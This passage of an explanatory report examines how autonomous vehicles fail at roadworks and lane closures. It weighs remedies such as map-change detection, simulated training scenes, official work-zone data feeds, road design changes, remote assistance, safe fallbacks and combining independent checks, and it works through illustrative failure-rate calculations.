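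Adding a sensor also cannot fix a fault in a later stage of processing. The Waymo cars that entered closed lanes had lidar, as did the Apollo Go car that fell into the pit. Before paying for more hardware, a developer should replay the failures and check whether the existing sensors recorded the barrier. If they did, the developer should spend the money on those later stages instead.

### Detecting that the stored map is out of date

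A stored map can keep a car going when its cameras fail, but the map may be out of date. *ReSMap* tested a network that combines camera and satellite images, using satellite images taken several years apart from the drives. With all seven cameras switched off, one version still scored 46.9 mAP on places absent from its training data, while a camera-only network fell to 0.2. This is useful protection against camera failure, but it would be hazardous at a lane closure, because without cameras the network can only draw the road as it was when the satellite image was taken.

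The car therefore needs to detect when the map doesn't match the road. Lambert and Hays (2021), in *Trust, but Verify*, built the first public dataset for this from 1,043 short drives in six US cities. More than 200 of the drives contain real changes. Because real changes are rare, they trained their networks by using software to alter correct maps, for instance by deleting a crosswalk or adding a bike lane. Each network received the map and the sensor data and classified them as matching or not.

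One of the best networks reached 84 percent accuracy on artificial changes but 72 percent on real ones in the camera's view. It caught 67 percent of the real changes and correctly identified 78 percent of the unchanged scenes. In a control experiment that helps explain the drop, a network that received only the map, with no sensor data, also scored 84 percent on the artificial changes but 54 percent on the real ones. It had learned to spot doctored maps, another case of shortcut learning.

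False alarms are an even bigger obstacle. Lambert and Hays estimated that a car encounters a changed crosswalk or lane layout in about 55 of every million 30-metre squares of city map. At the accuracies above, a million squares would produce about 37 correct alarms and 220,000 false ones. A car that slowed for every alarm would be undriveable, though averaging over several frames would reduce the false ones. Lambert and Hays concluded that such networks were not yet accurate enough for use in a car.

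Their study is now five years old, but progress since then looks modest. *RTMap* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer network on added and removed crosswalks from the same dataset. The network correctly classified 48.9 percent of changed cases and 66.0 percent of unchanged ones. Its average was 57.4 percent, compared with 54.1 for the older method and 50 for guessing. The paper describes the network as highly sensitive to changes, although the network missed more than half of them.

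Lambert and Hays also left out temporary changes, which are far more common in cities, and suggested handling them with onboard object detection. For roadworks, this makes map-change detection depend on the cone detector it was supposed to back up.

A more modest approach is to train the mapping network to rely less on the map. *NavMapFusion* (2025) found that its network sometimes omitted roads that the sensors had recorded but the map lacked. When more than 70 percent of the map's lines were missing, the network did worse than with no map. Randomly deleting 10 percent of the lines during training made performance decline more gradually as lines went missing, and reduced it only slightly when the map was complete. *Uni-PrevPredMap* (Peng et al., 2025) similarly trains one network both with and without a map.

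Missing lane lines are an easier problem than wrong ones, and after a lane closure the map still shows the old lines. A fair test needs real closures and two controls: the same network without the map, and the same network without the cameras.

### Generated scenes from learned world models

The doctored maps are also a reason for caution about artificial training data in general, which has become much more realistic. In February, Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model, a network that generates driving scenes as matching camera images and lidar data. Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a large and varied set of videos, so it can produce events that Waymo's cars have never recorded. It is a learned generative model in the sense used in the previous section, and Waymo describes it as a simulator, separate from the software that drives the car.

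Engineers can control a scene by changing the car's actions, the layout of the road and other traffic, or a text description. The network can also convert ordinary dashcam video into camera and lidar data. Layout control is the most promising of these methods for roadworks. An engineer could change only the distance between cones, keeping the street and lighting the same, to find the spacing at which the car stops treating them as a boundary.

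Waymo's published examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac, but no lane closure, and the announcement reports no measured improvement in perception or safety. Two months later, Waymo's cars began driving into freeway construction zones, and Waymo also recalled them that year over flooded lanes. These events show that having such a simulator is not evidence that a car can handle the scenes in it. They don't prove that the generated scenes failed, because Waymo has not disclosed which ones it trained on or how the cars would have performed without them.

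Lou Tiancheng, chief technology officer of the robotaxi company Pony.ai, argues in KrASIA that photorealism is a poor measure of these models. He says a simulator must also reproduce how other road users react and how risk develops after the car acts, and that without checks against reality, more simulation may only amplify hidden errors. He has a commercial interest in the subject and offers no measurements, but his point applies to roadworks. If a generator always places cones 10 feet apart because that looks right, a car trained on its scenes may never learn to join cones 130 feet apart into a line.

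The best evidence that simulation helps here comes from Xie and colleagues, who used a conventional simulator and found that adding simulated work zones to real recordings improved planning. To check a learned generator, a developer could first use it to recreate a real closure and compare the detector's output on the original and the copy. The developer could then train one version of the system with generated scenes and one without, and test both on real closures that were not used with the generator.

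### Official work-zone data feeds

Road agencies know about most closures before any car reaches them. U.S. DOT's *Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx)* describes a common format of the same name that agencies can use to publish this information, partly for automated cars. Participation is voluntary.

The format is becoming a formal standard, set out in AASHTO, ITE and NEMA's *Connected Work Zones Implementation Guide and Standard v01.00* (2024). A record can contain the work zone's location, its start and end times, and whether it is active. It can also list which lanes are closed, where the tapers are, the temporary speed limit, the position and status of devices such as arrow boards, and whether workers are present. A car receives this information miles before it reaches the work zone, and would otherwise have to infer much of it from cones.

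U.S. DOT Volpe Center's *Enhanced Work Zone Data Exchange Program Improves Roadway Safety* (2026) counts 40 active feeds as of June 2026, ten of them new or updated since July 2025. This count does not measure the share of closures the feeds contain, and some feeds cover only a county, a toll road or a group of national parks.

Delay is equally hard to measure. In ITE's *Connected Work Zone Verification and Validation Survey Results* (2025), California's transport department, Caltrans, reports updating its data one to two minutes after work-zone information changes. But that interval starts when someone enters the change, which may be well after a crew puts out the first cone. Caltrans handles about 50,000 closure requests a month and describes its use of WZDx as research and pilot projects. It lists getting timely updates from all work zones among its difficulties.

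Colorado, one of the most advanced states, relies mainly on planned events that staff at its traffic centre record after hearing from contractors. Arrow boards that transmit their position improve the data, but only a limited number of work zones have them. The state has no good way to link an arrow board to a particular work zone, so its software infers the link from place and time. For some events Colorado has only the two end points, and a straight line between them may not follow the road.

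Connected devices are the most promising way to close these gaps because they can show whether a work zone is actually operating and exactly where, according to the National Academies' *Data Integration, Sharing, and Management for Transportation Planning and Traffic Operations* (2025). Even a short reporting delay matters for brief closures. If a crew reports a six-hour closure 20 minutes late, cars encounter it without advance notice for 5.6 percent of its duration (20/360).

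A closure listed in the feed is a good reason for a car to slow down or change route, but the car should not treat a missing record as evidence that the lane is open. To test a feed, an assessor could send observers or camera cars to a random sample of roads, note every closure they find, and check whether the feed already listed it with the correct lane and location. The sample should also include closures that the feed still lists after the crew has left, because drivers and developers learn to ignore a feed with too many of them.

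### Changing the road instead of the car

Agencies can also make work zones easier to perceive. Removing old lines completely eliminates a conflicting cue, which is more reliable than training every make of car to ignore it. Wider edge lines, which TxDOT recommends, should help cameras detect the paint from farther away.

Placing drums closer together would help. In the earlier example, a car at 65 mph needed a sideways acceleration of 5.1 m/s² to slip between drums 130 feet apart. Halving the gap halves the time available and so quadruples the acceleration to about 20 m/s², which is more than twice the force of gravity and more than ordinary tyres can deliver. A planner that accounts for the car's physical limits would then reject the route even if it treated every drum as a separate obstacle. At 30 mph the required acceleration rises only from 1.1 to 4.4 m/s², so a slow car could still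 steer between the drums. Closer spacing also requires twice as many drums, and workers would spend more time beside traffic setting them out.

The evidence for new layouts is weaker than for training data, because no test described so far measures whether a new layout reduces wrong entries. Changes that help people can also backfire, as when reflective strips on clothing stopped one car from braking for a dummy. Agencies should try new devices with several makes of car before adopting them. Developers still have to test with untidy layouts, because a crew on an emergency repair may have only a few cones.

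### Remote human help

A person watching the car's camera feed can often work out in seconds what a row of cones means. Tandon and colleagues distinguish remote assistance, in which a person advises the car while its software keeps driving, from teleoperation, in which the person takes a more direct part in driving. One robotaxi company told US lawmakers that its remote staff give advice only when the car sends a request, and do not steer. Teleoperation gives the person more control but depends on a fast, unbroken connection.

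A car that has not recognised a closure will not request help with it, so remote advice mainly covers cases in which the system detects its own uncertainty. Advice is also slow relative to traffic. If an answer takes 10 seconds, a car at 65 mph travels 290 m while waiting, so it must have asked well before the taper or already slowed down.

Many cars can also request remote help at once. Tandon and colleagues mention a company with about 70 remote operators on duty at any time. Suppose a power cut or a storm makes 700 cars ask for help together, and each request takes one minute. The last cars would wait nine minutes for an operator, possibly in a traffic lane. A realistic test would include such a surge and closures that the remote staff don't know about, and it would count the cars that needed help but never asked for it.

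### Keeping the car out, and why stopping can be the wrong fallback

Excluding a condition from the operational design domain can in principle prevent all five kinds of failure, because the car never encounters that condition. Exclusion works best when the boundary is easy to identify. While Waymo's suspension of freeway driving lasts, its cars can't wrongly enter freeway closures, though trips are longer. A rule such as "avoid work zones" is much weaker, because applying it requires either a complete feed of work-zone locations or the same detector that failed.

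Conditions can also change during a trip. In severe weather in Austin in 2024, several robotaxis pulled over as their safety rules required, but some partly blocked traffic where they stopped, including on a ramp. An exclusion therefore needs a plan for how the car will leave when conditions change, with enough time to carry it out.

When a self-driving car cannot or should not continue a trip, the usual plan is to stop. SAE calls this a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Stopping is often right on a quiet street, but Tandon and colleagues collected public reports of cases where it was the wrong response. In 2023, San Francisco's transport agency described repeated unplanned stops that blocked buses and light rail. That same year, about ten robotaxis stopped together in one neighbourhood and could not clear the road. In 2026, a robotaxi in Austin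 reportedly stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting and obstructed an emergency medical crew. How often this happens is unclear from these cases, because companies and agencies report such incidents inconsistently.

Stopping in a fast lane is dangerous for the drivers behind. Suppose a truck changes lanes and reveals a stationary robotaxi 300 feet (91 m) ahead of a driver doing 65 mph. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier for the Xiaomi crash, the driver needs about 104 m to stop and hits the robotaxi at about 30 mph. Just before a taper, merging traffic is also filling the next lane, which leaves less room to swerve.

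A closed work area has no through traffic, but a car that stops there can block a reversing truck or the crew's way out, and it may not be able to leave without crossing the cones again. Driving on at speed past workers is worse. The least bad response is probably to slow to walking pace, stop clear of people and machines, and have a remote operator arrange the way out with the crew.

The best fallback begins well before the cones, while the car can still merge, take an exit or reach a wide shoulder. An assessor should record whether the car stops, where it stops and how many minutes it blocks a lane, because a test that scores every stop as a success would pass a car that stops in the middle of the road.

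### Combining two checks

Since every remedy fails sometimes, developers combine them. Take a hypothetical car with two checks for a closed lane: an onboard detector that looks for signs and cones, and a lookup in the official feed. Each misses 5 percent of closures, and the car avoids a closure if either check finds it. If the misses are independent, both fail together in

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

or 0.25 percent of closures, which is 25 in 10,000.

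Now suppose that in 3 percent of closures a crew begins an urgent repair with no warning sign, only a few cones, and no report to the traffic centre. The detector, which relies heavily on the sign, misses these closures, and so does the feed. Each check still misses 5 percent overall, so its miss rate *q* in the other 97 percent must satisfy 0.03 + 0.97*q* = 0.05, which gives *q* = 0.0206. The share that both miss is

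0.03 + 0.97 × 0.0206² = 0.0304

or about 304 closures in 10,000, twelve times as many as under independence. The individual miss rates have not changed, so testing each check separately would never reveal the difference.

Two components can also share a less obvious cause of failure. A sign reader and a world model that becomes more cautious after a ROAD WORK AHEAD sign both depend on that sign. A route planner and a map that get road closures from the same feed will both miss a closure that isn't reported there.

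Improving either check on ordinary closures would barely help. Even if both checks caught every ordinary closure, they would still miss the urgent repairs, which make up 300 in 10,000 closures. A third check that needs neither a sign nor a report, such as lidar software that detects rows of upright objects, would help far more. If it missed 10 percent of both ordinary closures and urgent repairs, the number missed by all three checks would fall to about 30 in 10,000.

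Extra checks also add false alarms. If each of the first two checks wrongly reports a closure on 1 percent of open stretches, and these errors are independent, the car reacts needlessly on about 2 percent of them. If it reacts by stopping in the lane, the added check may create more danger than it removes.

To measure the overlap, a developer has to run both checks on the same closures, taken from an independent list, and count the closures that both miss. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the joint miss rate is below 0.25 percent takes about 1,200 closures with no joint misses. Finding a large shared weakness takes far fewer closures, because the pair in this example would both fail about 30 times in 1,000, compared with two or three times for independent checks with the same miss rates.
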